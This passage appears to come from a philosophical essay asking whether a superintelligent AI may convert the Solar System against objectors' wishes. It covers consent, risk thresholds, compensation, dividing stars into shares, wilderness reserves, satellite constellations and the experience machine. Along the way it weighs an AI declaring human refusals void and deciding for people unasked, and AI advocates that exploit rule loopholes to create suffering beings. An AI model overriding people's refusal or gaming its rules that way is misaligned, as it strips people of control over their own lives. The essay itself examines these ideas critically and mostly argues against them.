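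A person's conduct can count as consent only if they could reasonably have acted otherwise. David Hume made this point in 1748 against Locke's idea that people consent to a government by staying in its territory. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, though he was carried aboard asleep and would have to leap into the sea to leave. Data & Society's *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* mentions people who hold phone-free gatherings and rideshare drivers in California who are organising against self-driving cars. The gatherings can keep AI out of an evening, and the drivers might keep it out of their trade, but none of these people could opt out of a superintelligence.

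Estlund proposes a third kind of consent, normative consent. After a plane crash, a flight attendant tells an unhurt passenger to help her with the injured, and he refuses to take her orders. Estlund thinks his refusal was wrong and therefore has no effect, so he is under her authority as if he had agreed. Unlike hypothetical consent, normative consent depends on what the passenger ought to agree to, whether or not he ever would.

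An AI could appeal to normative consent to override the 8 million, by declaring their refusal wrongful and therefore void. But the idea can't apply to everything. A man who ought to give his brother a kidney, and selfishly won't, still has the right to keep surgeons away from it. Being put at risk of death is more like losing a kidney than like taking orders for an hour. The astronomer also has decent reasons for refusing, unlike the passenger in the story, and the AI would be judging those reasons in a dispute to which it is a party.

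### Eight thousand vetoes

If one person in a million refuses, 8,000 people can each stop anything that affects everybody. In practice, somebody would always refuse. Even if each person had only a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all 8 billion agreed would be about 1 in 3,000. Some would refuse out of spite or by mistake, and others would refuse until they were paid.

Häggström thinks this makes the medical idea of informed consent a poor fit for large projects. Giving everyone a veto amounts to prohibition, and would have stopped much of the technical progress that made people richer. He also reports the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's objection to weaker versions, which is that nobody should call a procedure informed consent if individuals cannot opt out. Häggström concludes that AI companies need democratic consent instead, from well-informed voters in elections where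 AI risk is a central issue. This is the third answer, which most campaigners have held all along for much the same reason.

People also impose risks on each other in ordinary life without consent. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick asked how small a chance of violating someone's rights is enough to violate them. If any chance is enough, nobody may drive a car or fly a plane over a town. If no chance is enough, a stranger who points a revolver with one loaded chamber at your head and pulls the trigger wrongs you only if it fires. Madeleine Hayenhjelm and Jonathan Wolff, who surveyed the philosophical literature on imposing risk in 2012, likewise treat a flat ban on imposing risk as unworkable. Häggström says he imposes some risk of global catastrophe whenever he crosses a street, since a wrong turn in Sarajevo in 1914 helped to start a world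 war.

Refusing consent can also lead to deaths. Bostrom counts 170,000 deaths a day, or 62 million a year. He assumes that a successful launch would cut the yearly death rate to 0.07 per cent, which would mean about 5.6 million deaths a year. So if 8,000 people refused and delayed a successful launch by one year, 56 million people would die who otherwise would not have, or about 7,000 for each person who refused. Yudkowsky and Soares think that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that one could equally maintain that everyone will die if nobody builds it.

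Aguirre grants that waiting is "a real cost", since it will take longer to cure all diseases, but he thinks it is the better bet. He says almost everyone will still enjoy the benefits if people wait until superintelligence is safe, whereas a rushed launch could end everything. But at the present rate, 620 million people would die during a ten-year wait and miss those benefits, though better medicine built with ordinary AI tools, which Aguirre favours, would prevent some of those deaths.

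### A threshold for small risks

A defender of consent can drop the flat rule and require permission only for risks above some level. Road accidents kill about 1.2 million people a year, so an average person's yearly chance of dying in one is about 1 in 6,700. People accept that others may impose a risk of about this size on them without asking. Hansson has suggested a reason, which is that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to her advantage. Drivers endanger each other, and nearly everybody benefits by using the roads or eating food that came by lorry. The passengers in Häggström's taxi, by contrast, gain only five minutes in return for the risk.

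People disagree about how large a risk of everyone dying is acceptable. Häggström would dismiss a risk of 1 in 10³⁰. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths is 8,000, which he takes very seriously, though he is not sure it settles the matter. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the largest risk of extinction he would accept from AI his "Faust parameter". Partly because AI might save people from other dangers, he sets it at 2 per cent, which is more than 130 times the yearly risk of dying on the roads.

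Häggström also warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2 per cent risk, the chance of surviving 35 of them would be 0.98³⁵, or 49 per cent. The limit therefore has to cover all releases together, and somebody has to track their combined risk.

### Paying people for the risk

Nozick was willing to let people prohibit activities that were too dangerous, provided they compensated anyone the prohibition seriously disadvantaged, such as an epileptic forbidden to drive. Applying this to AI creates a difficulty for people who refuse to be put at risk, because they would seem to owe compensation to everyone whose cure they delayed.

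The developers could instead pay everyone they endanger. They would have to pay in advance, because no one would be left to pay or be paid if the launch killed everybody. The table is based on the assumption that each person would accept one dollar for each one-in-a-million chance of death, which is a low price. It also shows how long a delay would lead to as many expected deaths as the launch, on Bostrom's assumption about death rates after a launch.

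| Chance that a launch kills everyone | Expected deaths | Payment to everyone in advance | Delay that would cost as many lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | $8 billion | about 75 minutes |
| 1 in 6,700 (a year on the roads) | 1.2 million | $1.2 trillion | 8 days |
| 2 per cent (Aaronson's limit) | 160 million | $160 trillion | 2.8 years |
| 20 per cent | 1.6 billion | $1,600 trillion | 28 years |

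Aguirre puts the world's annual output at about $100 trillion, so a company could conceivably pay for a risk in the first two rows but not in the last two. The strict view is hardest to defend in the first row. Delaying a one-in-a-million risk by an afternoon would lead to more deaths than the risk itself, and it is hard to believe that one person should be able to insist on that delay.

A generous payment doesn't replace permission, just as it didn't when your neighbour sold your car. If people can turn the money down, the developers are asking for their consent, and some of the 8 million will refuse any amount.

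### Killing and letting die

A surgeon may not take the organs of one healthy visitor to save five patients. Most people think this is because killing the visitor would be worse than letting the five die. People who refuse a launch can similarly argue that disease and age kill those who die during the wait, and that they themselves kill nobody by refusing to let someone else gamble with their lives.

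This reply is strong when the risk is large but weakens as the risk shrinks, because someone who stops a rescue does more than let things happen. If a man cuts the rope hauling up a climber because it has a tiny chance of catching his foot, he has killed the climber. Whether a veto on AI is more like keeping your organs or cutting that rope depends on how dangerous the launch is, and experts disagree widely about that.

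The plausible form of the view therefore has a threshold. Nobody may expose others to more than a small total risk of death without their permission, but below that level a fair system that benefits them is enough. At Häggström's estimate of the present danger, or at Aaronson's limit, this view would still forbid anyone to launch a superintelligence today. At a risk of one in a million, it would allow a launch, and 8,000 people would lose their veto.

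### The verdict on the conversion case

The AI in the example forecasts correctly, so people who enter the simulation don't run the kind of risk that worries Häggström, but it must still ask them. It can't infer that the 7.992 billion consent from its prediction that they will be pleased, and it should usually wait until the children among them are old enough to decide. A girl born on the day of the offer could answer for herself eighteen years later. The people who built the AI may already have done wrong if building it endangered everybody.

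The 8 million can refuse to leave the Earth. Their refusal protects the planet as well as their bodies, because nobody can take it apart while they live on it. They need its air and gravity and a steady supply of sunlight, so the AI would have to keep the planet whole and make sure that its machines didn't darken the Sun, even if only one objector remained.

If the AI can dismantle Jupiter without endangering anyone on Earth, an astronomer who has spent her life studying the planet loses her work but isn't put at risk. If she had a veto over every serious loss, a single person could control what happens to the whole Solar System. Without such a veto, her refusal protects Jupiter only if she owns part of it, and a right not to be put at risk doesn't settle who owns a planet that nobody lives on.

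## The view that each person should get a share to run as they like

If an astronomer's refusal protects Jupiter only when she owns part of it, one solution is to give everyone a share. The fifth answer divides the planets and stars among the people who disagree about them and lets each person decide what happens to her own share. People then don't have to settle whether a simulated life is better than a physical one. They have to agree only on the size of the shares and on some rules about what may happen inside and between them, though those rules are difficult to work out.

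### Many utopias instead of one

Nozick ended *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* with a thought experiment. Imagine that you can create any world and its inhabitants, but each of them has the same power and may leave for a world of their own. As Thousand Nations' *Robert Nozick's Framework for Utopia* (2009) points out, leaving or creating a new world takes no effort or resources. Suppose you make yourself an emperor with a million subjects. Most of them would rather be emperors too, or citizens of a republic, so they leave. You keep revising your world until people stay because they couldn't do better elsewhere. Nozick calls such a world stable. He doesn't let you specify what the inhabitants want, because then you could imagine a million people who love being subjects.

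Stable worlds will differ, because people value different things and weigh the same values differently. Bader concludes in *The framework for utopia* that two people who disagree about the best institutions can't share a utopia, though each can have one. In real life, communities take the place of imagined worlds. Nozick thought the state should provide only a framework that protects people from force and fraud while they join communities, leave them or start new ones. According to Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023), he also thought it "enormously unlikely" that anyone could design the one ideal pattern for people so varied.

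Bader thinks Nozick's arguments for the minimal state fall short, and points to two ways real communities differ from imagined worlds. First, people can lose a lot by leaving a real community. A woman who stays in a strict religious village because she would otherwise lose her house and her friends isn't living in her utopia, however stable the village is. Second, real communities interfere with each other, and some use force.

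A powerful AI could carry anyone anywhere free of charge and put light years between people who dislike each other. But someone could also ask it to build a million people who love being subjects, which Nozick forbids.

### A universe for each person

In *Personal Universes* (2019), the computer scientist Yampolskiy proposes giving each person a simulated universe that adjusts itself to that person's own extrapolated volition. He divides the problem of giving an AI human values into three parts: learning what each person values, combining the results, and building a system that acts on them. He assumes that someone will solve the first part. Separate universes would let the AI skip the second, which he regards as the hardest and perhaps impossible without sacrificing somebody.

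Such a universe wouldn't have to be fair or free of pain. Its owner could be a king, a slave or the only selfish person in a world of altruists, and the other inhabitants could be characters with no inner life. Owners could visit each other's universes, or share one if they accepted a common set of values, and "divorce" if it went badly. Yampolskiy also suggests making people forget that they are in a simulation, so that the world around them still feels real.

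Yampolskiy claims that giving each person their own simulated universe is strictly better for everyone except people who want others to be worse served. That overlooks people who care about the real world. An astronomer who wants to study the actual Jupiter doesn't wish anyone harm, and a perfect copy would satisfy her only if she had forgotten that it was a copy. Yampolskiy does list the effect of living in a "fake" world among the open questions. He also admits that a superintelligence would still have to run the physical world, like an operating system, and allocate resources to all the universes. So his claim that a failure of the AI would harm only simulated people holds for the AI inside one universe, but not for the one that runs the hardware.

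A later proposal, Roko's *The ELYSIUM Proposal* (2024), leaves room for physical territory. It suggests separate utopias, each designed by an AI advocate that works out what its owner would want on reflection. Owners could pool their resources, and there would be some baseline rules, including bans on unwanted torture and on using a utopia as a weapon. One commenter thought that nobody's reflective self would choose a physical utopia because a virtual one is strictly better, and Roko replied that this might be true.

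### Why small shares might be enough

The case for giving each person a share is much stronger when there is a great deal to divide. Bostrom and colleagues estimate that between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ stars are within reach, assuming no other civilisation has claimed them. An equal split among 8 billion people would give each person between 125 million and 12.5 billion stars. An equal share of the Solar System's planets, by contrast, would have the mass of a ball of rock 60 kilometres across, and most of that mass would be gas from Jupiter.

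Two of the aims that Bostrom and colleagues recommend bear directly on shares. Under "universal benefit", everybody who is alive at the transition, or whom it might harm, should "get some share of the benefit" as compensation for the risk. The paper doesn't say that the shares should be equal, and a pension would be enough to satisfy this aim. The other aim, "epsilon-magnanimity", is named after the letter that mathematicians use for a very small quantity. It means granting a wide range of wishes once that takes only "a minute fraction of total resources". The wishes must be ones that resources can fully satisfy, and that people have little objection to apart from the resources they use.

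Their example is a state rich enough to give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1 per cent of its income. Whether it gives 0.1 per cent or 10 per cent matters much less than whether it gives anything at all. They also calculate that giving every person $40,000 a year would take 5 per cent of world output once the economy had grown 50 to 75 times larger, or about six doublings.

Neither aim says that people should run their shares themselves, but Bostrom and colleagues come closer to that when they discuss power. They say most people would rather be sure of controlling one life, their own, than have a 10 per cent chance of controlling ten lives and a 90 per cent chance of controlling none. Since nobody yet knows who will end up in charge, nearly everyone has a selfish reason to agree in advance that each person will keep control of at least their own life.

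The astronomers' wish seems to qualify for epsilon-magnanimity, because other people's only objection to unconverted planets is the loss of resources. Whether that loss is minute depends on what people can reach at the time. Leaving the Solar System's planets alone gives up everything on offer if there is nothing else to divide, but less than one part in 10¹⁸ once other stars are in reach.

### Ninety-nine parts to one

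Two groups of equal power have 10¹⁸ stars to divide. The expanders want as many happy lives as possible, so their satisfaction grows in proportion to their stars, and they score one point for each 1 per cent of the total. The homebodies want good lives near people they love, and extra stars help them less and less. Their satisfaction grows with the logarithm of the number of stars they hold, so they score zero for a single star and gain a point for each tenfold increase. If the groups fight, each has an even chance of winning all but one star, which the loser keeps.

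| Outcome | Expanders | Homebodies |
|---|---|---|
| Each gets half | 50 | 17.7 |
| Expanders get 99%, homebodies 1% | 99 | 16 |
| They fight (average result) | 50 | 9 |

Moving from the equal split to 99/1 nearly doubles the expanders' score and lowers the homebodies' score by less than a tenth. Still, homebodies who already own half the stars have no reason to give up 49 per cent for nothing, so they will accept the 99/1 split only if the alternative is worse or the expanders add something to the offer. The homebodies would prefer any share larger than a billionth of the stars to fighting for the whole, and the expanders would prefer any share larger than half, so both sides would rather accept any deal that gives the homebodies between a billionth and a half than fight. A standard formula by the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains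 over fighting, gives the homebodies about 2.8 per cent.

If the two groups start with equal shares, the expanders could offer the homebodies the stars they like best, or a promise to leave them alone forever, in exchange for the rest. This can work even if the two groups' scores aren't comparable, because each group only compares its own options.

### Trading over right and wrong

Toby Ord's *Moral Trade* (2015) describes exchanges that people make because of what they think is right, and not only because of what they want for themselves. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give the example of Annie, who cares about recycling, and Bob, who cares about litter. Bob starts to recycle in return for Annie no longer dropping litter, and both think the world is better for it. On a much larger scale, people with ordinary moral views might take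 the Milky Way while total utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of wellbeing, took all the other galaxies. Each side would then get a future close to the best it could imagine.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think trade would work poorly between groups that both want as much as possible. They also warn that the homebodies may change, because people who are already very rich may be left wanting only more, such as extra copies of themselves or more galaxies than a rival has. So a bargain might go far better if it is struck early, while most people still want things that a small share can satisfy. Great wealth also hasn't made people especially generous so far. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that billionaires give away about 6 per cent of what their fortunes could earn each year. That would be ample for epsilon-magnanimity, as long as some of it went to the wishes of people like the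 astronomers.

### Threats, and people who want others stopped

Unlike a trade, a threat gives one side reason to wish the other didn't exist. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, Alice can demand some of Bob's stars in exchange for not breeding and tormenting animals. Whether he agrees or refuses, he would have been better off if she had never had a share. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that carrying out even a few threats could ruin an otherwise excellent future, because creating misery may take far fewer resources than creating anything good enough to outweigh it. On Yudkowsky's figures for Heaven and Hell, using 1 per cent of the stars to create misery would be enough to ruin it.

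They suggest preventing threats even if that requires considerable sacrifice, but they doubt that everyone would agree to a legal system that reliably prevented them. They say they haven't studied threats in depth, and note that there is little public writing on them, partly because learning about threats can make them more likely.

Another danger comes from people who only want to stop what their neighbours are doing. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority could ban things that it doesn't much value but a minority values highly. Roko expected people to haggle over what rights they had in each other's utopias, and admitted that he had no fully satisfactory solution. He suggested letting anyone cancel a project in another person's utopia by giving up as many resources as the project used. The system would then destroy both amounts, which would give both sides good reason to negotiate.

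Cederborg, whose criticism of the parliament with a lottery appeared earlier, showed in the comments how this could go wrong. Suppose 100 people have equal shares, and 55 of them hate the other 45. The 55 can use 45 of their shares to cancel everything the 45 are doing, including running the computers that keep them alive. That destroys 90 shares and leaves ten for the 55 to live on. If a share is 125 million stars, each of them still has nearly 23 million. The more resources there are to divide, the less people sacrifice by using some to hurt others. Roko replied that a majority so determined would never let anyone set up the scheme. Cederborg answered that today's people would set it up, before their advocates had worked out what they could do with it.

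### Cruelty and children inside a share

Roko thinks that separation removes most of the need for police, because people mostly hurt those who live near them. That is probably true of burglary and assault. Separation doesn't help anyone who lives inside the share, and some of those people will have had no choice about living there.

Cederborg's example is a man called Bob who has no wish to hurt anyone but believes that an ethical AI must punish heretics. Steve, who lives in another utopia, is a heretic. Bob's advocate may not torture anybody, and may create only people who would agree to exist. Without breaking either rule, it designs a version of Steve who considers it his duty to exist and who suffers terribly from his own inner conflicts. Roko proposed to keep Bob and his advocate from knowing that Steve exists. Cederborg thought this would mean deleting a large part of Bob's memory,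 and that the advocate would still have a motive to look for heretics. More fundamentally, he argues that people can't write rules that anticipate every trick of an AI cleverer than they are. He would rather stop such AIs from adopting hostile wishes, with a rule like the one he proposed for the parliament. Roko is right that a strong enough enforcer could uphold the rules, but it wouldn't stop anything that the rules had failed to forbid.

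Roko expects most people to want a utopia full of other people with themselves at the top, and gives the example of a man in a volcano lair with a harem of women who exist only to adore him. The women consent, but whoever designed them also designed their willingness, which Nozick's rule was meant to prevent. Roko would ask whether each woman understands her situation and how much of her life is miserable. He notes that a ban on making her would deprive her of a life she might enjoy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, Nozick later held that a society may force people only to respect each other's negative rights, meaning rights not to suffer interference. That protects the women from violence but does not address whether anyone may design them.

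The same problem arises with children, even without new technology. Roko quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who imagined an archipelago of communities under one light government. Every child there would attend a class, taught by a government representative, about the other communities and how to leave for one of them. This is a good safeguard, but it means that no parent fully controls their own share. A sect that believes outside ideas will damn its children would regard the class as an invasion.

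This view also needs a rule for what share a child receives. If each new person gets a fresh share, the families that have the most children will end up with most of the shares. Bostrom and colleagues face a similar problem with votes for digital minds, which could copy themselves very quickly, and mention splitting a parent's vote among its offspring as one option. If a share of 125 million stars were split this way among a hundred children, each would get more than a million stars, but if it were split among a billion copies of a digital mind, each would get an eighth of a star.

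### Who draws the borders

Somebody first has to decide who gets a share and how large it is. People could dispute even equal shares for everyone alive, which may look like the obvious choice. A rich country could propose shares in proportion to wealth, and others would ask about people born the following year. Roko imagined a negotiation with the help of AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the result of a negotiation depends on how powerful each party is. A commenter on Roko's post suggested that a superintelligence with the right values could simply impose an equal division of computing power. That would be quicker, but the AI would again be deciding for people without asking them.

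Nozick would have objected to any rule that kept shares equal, because he thought free exchange disrupts any fixed distribution. If people may sell their shares or gamble them away, a few of them could own most of the stars within a generation. But people who are forbidden to do this don't fully own their shares.

The division also favors some views over others. People who believe that all of humanity should live under one law, or that suffering anywhere is their business, lose under it, and some of them are worth listening to. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that many countries abolished slavery under pressure from Britain. A rule of strict respect for borders would have limited Britain to ending slavery in its own territory.

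Sparrow holds that people at the mercy of a friendly AI are unfree, and would say that granting shares changes little, because an AI that can give a person 125 million stars can take them back. Its power would be like that of Nozick's minimal state, except that nobody could vote it out. A defender can fairly reply that it would make far fewer decisions than an AI that ran everything, and that people are better off under an AI that leaves them alone than under one that runs their lives. Bostrom and colleagues mention a different route to a generous future, in which many actors with different values each hold some real influence. If owners had AIs strong enough to defend their own borders, no single AI would rule them, but they would depend on a balance of power, and Alice would be free to make her threats.

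### What the astronomers could buy

On this view, the AI may not convert the whole Solar System, because most of it belongs to other people and some of it belongs to the 8 million objectors. If only the planets are divided, the objectors' pooled share is 0.1 per cent of the mass, which is too small to include the Earth, as in the bargain over a lottery. If the stars are included, the objectors own at least 10¹⁵ of them, as many as in several thousand galaxies.

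They could then offer a trade. All the planets together have about a 750th of the mass of the Sun, so people who care only about how much computing they can do should gladly swap them for one ordinary star elsewhere. But a probe at a tenth of the speed of light would need more than 40 years to reach even the nearest star, and someone who is dying now may not want to wait. Still, 8 million people with 10¹⁵ stars can offer very generous terms, and more patient people might agree to wait.

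Trade works because the planets are worth more to the astronomers than to anyone else. It fails when two people want the same thing for its own sake. Some people want the Earth left wild while others want it full of cities, and no other city can replace Jerusalem for the people who want it. Trade also can't satisfy two rivals who each want to own more galaxies than the other. An astronomer may also want something that no single share contains, such as a night sky that nobody has arranged. If her neighbours enclose their stars to power computers, those stars will disappear from her sky, even though nobody has crossed her border.

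## People who want to keep studying the physical world

An astronomer can lose the chance to study part of the sky without losing anything she owns. The 8 million objectors in the conversion case could lose what they care about in three ways. The AI could destroy or alter the things they study. It could leave those things alone but cut people off from them, for instance by moving everyone into a simulation. Or it could leave people their planets and telescopes but work out all the answers before they do. A remedy for one of these losses may not address the others.

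### Leaving most of the Solar System as it is

Rocks and ice keep a record of how the planets formed, and an AI that melted them down would erase it. It could scan them first, but a scan would record only what somebody thought to measure. In 2008 researchers found traces of water in volcanic glass that Apollo astronauts had brought back from the Moon more than 35 years earlier. Previous instruments had not been sensitive enough to find it. If the first laboratories had measured the samples and thrown them away, nobody could have looked again.

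One answer is to keep most of the Solar System's exploitable material in reserve. Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, propose that people use no more than one-eighth of it while their economy keeps growing exponentially. The rest would be wilderness, which people could visit and study but not mine or settle. The limit applies to the total, so people could use one place heavily if they used less of another. The total excludes the Sun, and perhaps Jupiter if lifting material out of its gravity proves impractical.

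The one-eighth limit is based on how quickly growth would use up the rest. Iron production has grown by roughly 3.5 per cent a year since the early Industrial Revolution. At that rate, use doubles every 20 years, so going from one-eighth of a resource to all of it takes three doublings, or 60 years. Elvis and Milligan estimate that a space economy growing this fast would reach one-eighth in about 400 years and would then have 60 years in which to stop growing. At 10 per cent a year, it would have only 22 years to stop. The Kuiper Belt, a ring of icy bodies beyond Neptune, may hold ten times as much material as the asteroid belt, but at 3.5 per cent growth it would add only about 60 years. Elvis and Milligan want people to adopt the limit now, before anyone has a large financial interest in breaking it.

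One-eighth of the iron in the asteroid belt is more than a million times the known reserves on Earth, though some will find the limit too strict. Measuring an eighth is a harder problem. Elvis and Milligan suggest using surface area for planets and mass for asteroids, and they accept that mining companies would lobby for whichever measure suited them.

The proposal helps astronomers less than it seems to. Elvis and Milligan say they mainly want to avoid running out of resources, not to protect nature from people. Their limit is a warning point for people who underestimate growth and can't stop in time, and an AI that forecasts correctly doesn't need one. Astronomers might benefit more from another of their recommendations, that scientists survey the whole Solar System before anyone chooses which eighth to use. At the present rate of 15 planetary missions a decade, it would take about 130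 years to visit each of the nearly 200 worlds that gravity has made round.

According to *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025), other writers want to protect planets and moons because they believe people have obligations to these places themselves. They cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as evidence that protection can work. These are weak precedents for a world with a powerful optimiser, because they rely on governments and courts to enforce them. Strict protection could also shut out scientists. A geologist could not drill on Mars, for example, if nothing from Earth were allowed to disturb it.

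### What a reserve would cost

Elvis and Milligan treat the Solar System as closed because a journey to another star would take centuries. If an AI could send machines to other stars, their argument about running out of material would be much weaker, but keeping a reserve would mean giving up very little.

The universe is expanding at an accelerating rate, so there are galaxies that nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are still within reach, containing between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. About three galaxies slip out of reach every year. The table uses that rate to compare what would be lost by keeping a reserve with what would be lost by setting out late.

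| What the AI leaves alone | Share of what it could reach | Delay that would lose as much |
|---|---|---|
| The Solar System | at most 1 star in 10²¹ | under a thousandth of a second |
| The Milky Way | 1 galaxy in 20 billion | 4 months |
| The Local Group, our galaxy and its 54 companions | 1 part in 360 million | 18 years |
| Every galaxy within reach | all of it | none |

These figures assume travel at nearly the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the AI could reach only a thousandth as much, which matches the estimate of 10¹⁸ to 10²⁰ stars by Bostrom and colleagues. The Milky Way would then be one in 20 million reachable galaxies. Ord also sees no reason to hurry, since even a million years' delay would reduce what the AI could reach by only about one part in 5,000. An AI that adds up benefits over the whole future should therefore readily let the astronomers keep the Solar System.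 People who want more computing power within their own lifetimes would lose much more if it were left alone, because they could not get the material anywhere else for several decades. Some of the asteroid belt might be enough for them.

A reserve does not satisfy someone who studies distant galaxies. People and their machines could reach less than 5 per cent of the galaxies that astronomers can now observe, so the rest are already safe. But the reachable galaxies are the nearest ones, which telescopes show in most detail. If the AI kept them all as they are, it could use nothing outside the Milky Way.

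She would see almost no difference. Machines that set out today for a galaxy a billion light years away would take at least a billion years to arrive, and the light from whatever they did there would take at least another billion to come back. Even if she lived for 1,400 years, as in Bostrom's example, she could see changes only in stars within 700 light years, which is a few million of the Milky Way's hundred billion or more. So her complaint has to be on behalf of later astronomers or the galaxies themselves, and the threats to her own view are much closer to Earth.

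### A million satellites

On 30 January 2026 the rocket company SpaceX applied to launch up to a million satellites that would work as data centres for AI. About 16,000 working satellites are in orbit now. According to the public notice from the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026), which licenses satellites, SpaceX called the project a first step towards a "Kardashev II-level civilization", one that can use the full power of its star. KSL's *US authorizes SpaceX to deploy 1 million satellites for AI data centers* reports that SpaceX cited cheap, nearly constant solar power, and the FCC cited rapidly growing demand for AI computing. Nobody proposed the satellites to harm astronomy.

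Until 6 March, anyone could comment on SpaceX's application or petition against it. SpaceX then had until 16 March to answer, and the objectors had another week to reply. The American Astronomical Society asked the FCC to refuse the application, arguing that the satellites would be larger and brighter than existing ones and visible for more of the night, that their radio signals would interfere with radio telescopes, and that waste heat from the computers would brighten the sky at infrared wavelengths. In an April filing, the American Astronomical Society (2026) said that large constellations lead to lost data and therefore fewer discoveries, which threatened "significant harm to the members of our Society".

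In reply, SpaceX (2026) said it would design the satellites to be dim, aiming for visual magnitude 7, just too faint to see with the naked eye. In July, DarkSky International and two other environmental groups (2026) petitioned the FCC to study the environmental effects of all such projects together.

The FCC approved the project on 25 November. It found that the satellites serve "the public interest" and dismissed environmental concerns as outside its authority, according to KIOS's *FCC says SpaceX can deploy 1 million satellites for data centers* (2026). It granted the approval without an environmental review, which critics say the law requires (Conley's *Environmental Advocates, Astronomers Denounce FCC Approval* (2026) quotes several of them). On optical astronomy, the FCC accepted SpaceX's promise to coordinate with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American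 astronomy. The licence does not formally require SpaceX to do so, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Plan for 1 Million Satellites Could Waste Taxpayer Dollars* (2026) reports that astronomers now complain about this. They had also argued that no other licensing agency could deal with the problem.

Astronomers had run into the same gap in authority in July, when the FCC licensed a satellite built to reflect sunlight onto the Earth and said it had no authority over the reflected light (Zhang 2026, *FCC Approves Reflecting Satellite Opposed by Astronomers*). Washington has failed for a decade to agree on who should write rules for new activities in space, according to Astronomy's *FCC approves Reflect Orbital filing for mirror in space*.

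The astronomers did better with SpaceX's earlier Starlink satellites, which provide internet access. According to the NSF, SpaceX signed agreements in 2019 and 2022 that fulfilled conditions of its licences. It tried mirror film and darker paint, published its satellites' orbits so that observers could work around them, and agreed to keep its main radio beams off important telescopes while they were observing. The astronomical society says the design changes reduced the harm but did not end it. SpaceX also agreed to work towards a recommendation to keep its satellites at about 700 kilometres or lower. The new ones may orbit as high as 1,002 kilometres, where sunlight reaches them for more of the night.

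The harm may never happen. SpaceX warned investors that the technology was "unproven", and the astrophysicist Adam Becker calls the plan a fantasy. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that SpaceX must submit more documents before it can use the orbits above 600 kilometres, and could lose the licence if it misses its deadlines, the last of which is in 2040.

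Still, the astronomers made their case to a body that had no way to take their loss into account. An AI could make the same mistake if its goal did not include anyone's wish to see the sky. Even if it left every planet untouched, it could still blind the telescopes, because solar-powered computers give off heat wherever they orbit. A reserve for astronomers therefore has to protect the view of the sky as well as the planets.

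### What a simulation can teach

An AI that moved the astronomers into a simulation could give them a perfectly dark sky, but they would learn from it only what the builder had put in. Suppose somebody in 1850 had built a simulated Solar System that ran on Newton's laws. Mercury's real orbit turns 43 seconds of arc a century faster than those laws predict, and explaining this discrepancy in 1915 was one of the first successes of Einstein's theory of gravity. Astronomers inside the simulation would have had no discrepancy to explain, because Mercury's orbit there would have followed Newton's laws exactly.

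A simulation can surprise the people inside it, and even its builder, because nobody can foresee all the consequences of a set of laws. If the AI knew the true laws of physics, it could simulate them accurately, but the inhabitants would have to trust that it had. They also couldn't learn what lies under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa unless somebody had looked there in the physical world.

Nozick, who proposed a framework of many utopias in which everyone has a world of their own, asked earlier in the same book whether a simulated life would be enough. His experience machine would give you any experiences you liked, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, while you floated in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain. You would choose two years of experiences at a time, and once inside you would think they were real. He thought people would refuse, for three reasons. They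 want to do things, not only experience doing them. They want to be a certain sort of person, and somebody in a tank isn't any sort. The third reason, which is the one an astronomer would give, is that the machine limits them to a reality that people have made, with no contact with anything deeper.

Most people who read Nozick's story refuse to enter the machine. In a 2020 survey of professional philosophers by David Bourget and David Chalmers, 77 per cent said they would not enter and 13 per cent said they would. But people might refuse only because they are attached to the life they already have.

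Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* by reversing the story. He asked American students to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life so far had been a simulation, and offering to disconnect them. Of those told that they were really prisoners in a maximum-security jail, 87 per cent chose to stay connected. Half of those told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco stayed, as did 46 per cent of those told nothing about their real life. If the students had cared only about reality, they would have left even for the jail, and if they had cared only about pleasant lives, far more than half should have left for Monaco. Only about two dozen students read each version, so chance alone could have shifted each percentage by 20 points.

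In *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, Dan Weijers (2014) reports that about 84 per cent of his students refused a machine like Nozick's, some for irrelevant reasons, such as that it might break down. To try to remove any preference for the familiar, he then described a stranger who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and half in reality, with nearly all his best times in the machine. Asked what would be best for this man from now on, 55 per cent chose the machine. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) found in *Nozick's Experience Machine: An Empirical Study* that 29 per cent of people would use the machine, but 53 per cent would take a pill with similar effects and 89 per cent would take one that improved their abilities. They conclude that people care about keeping in touch with the world, which a pill lets them do.

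These results suggest that familiarity explains a good part of the refusals but not all of them. Even with the familiar life removed from the question, 45 per cent of Weijers's students thought a less pleasant real life would be better for the stranger. The astronomer can also ask herself whether, if she had grown up in a simulation and learned that there were real planets outside, she would want to see them. A person whose work is finding out what lies behind appearances very probably would, so her wish is not just a preference for what she is used to.

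The conversion's simulation is better than Nozick's machine in one important way, because the people in it would be together. Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds can be real places where people do real things and have real friends. That seems right, and it answers Nozick's first two reasons fairly well. It doesn't answer the third, because even if people in a virtual world have real friends, the world around them is still entirely the builder's work.

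The AI could partly answer this objection by leaving real telescopes and probes outside the simulation and connecting them to it. Astronomers already do much of their work this way, receiving images from space telescopes as data. They would also need the planets to stay where they are, and some assurance that the data came from outside. The AI would control the connection, so it should let anyone who doubted the data leave and check.

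### An AI that finds the answers first

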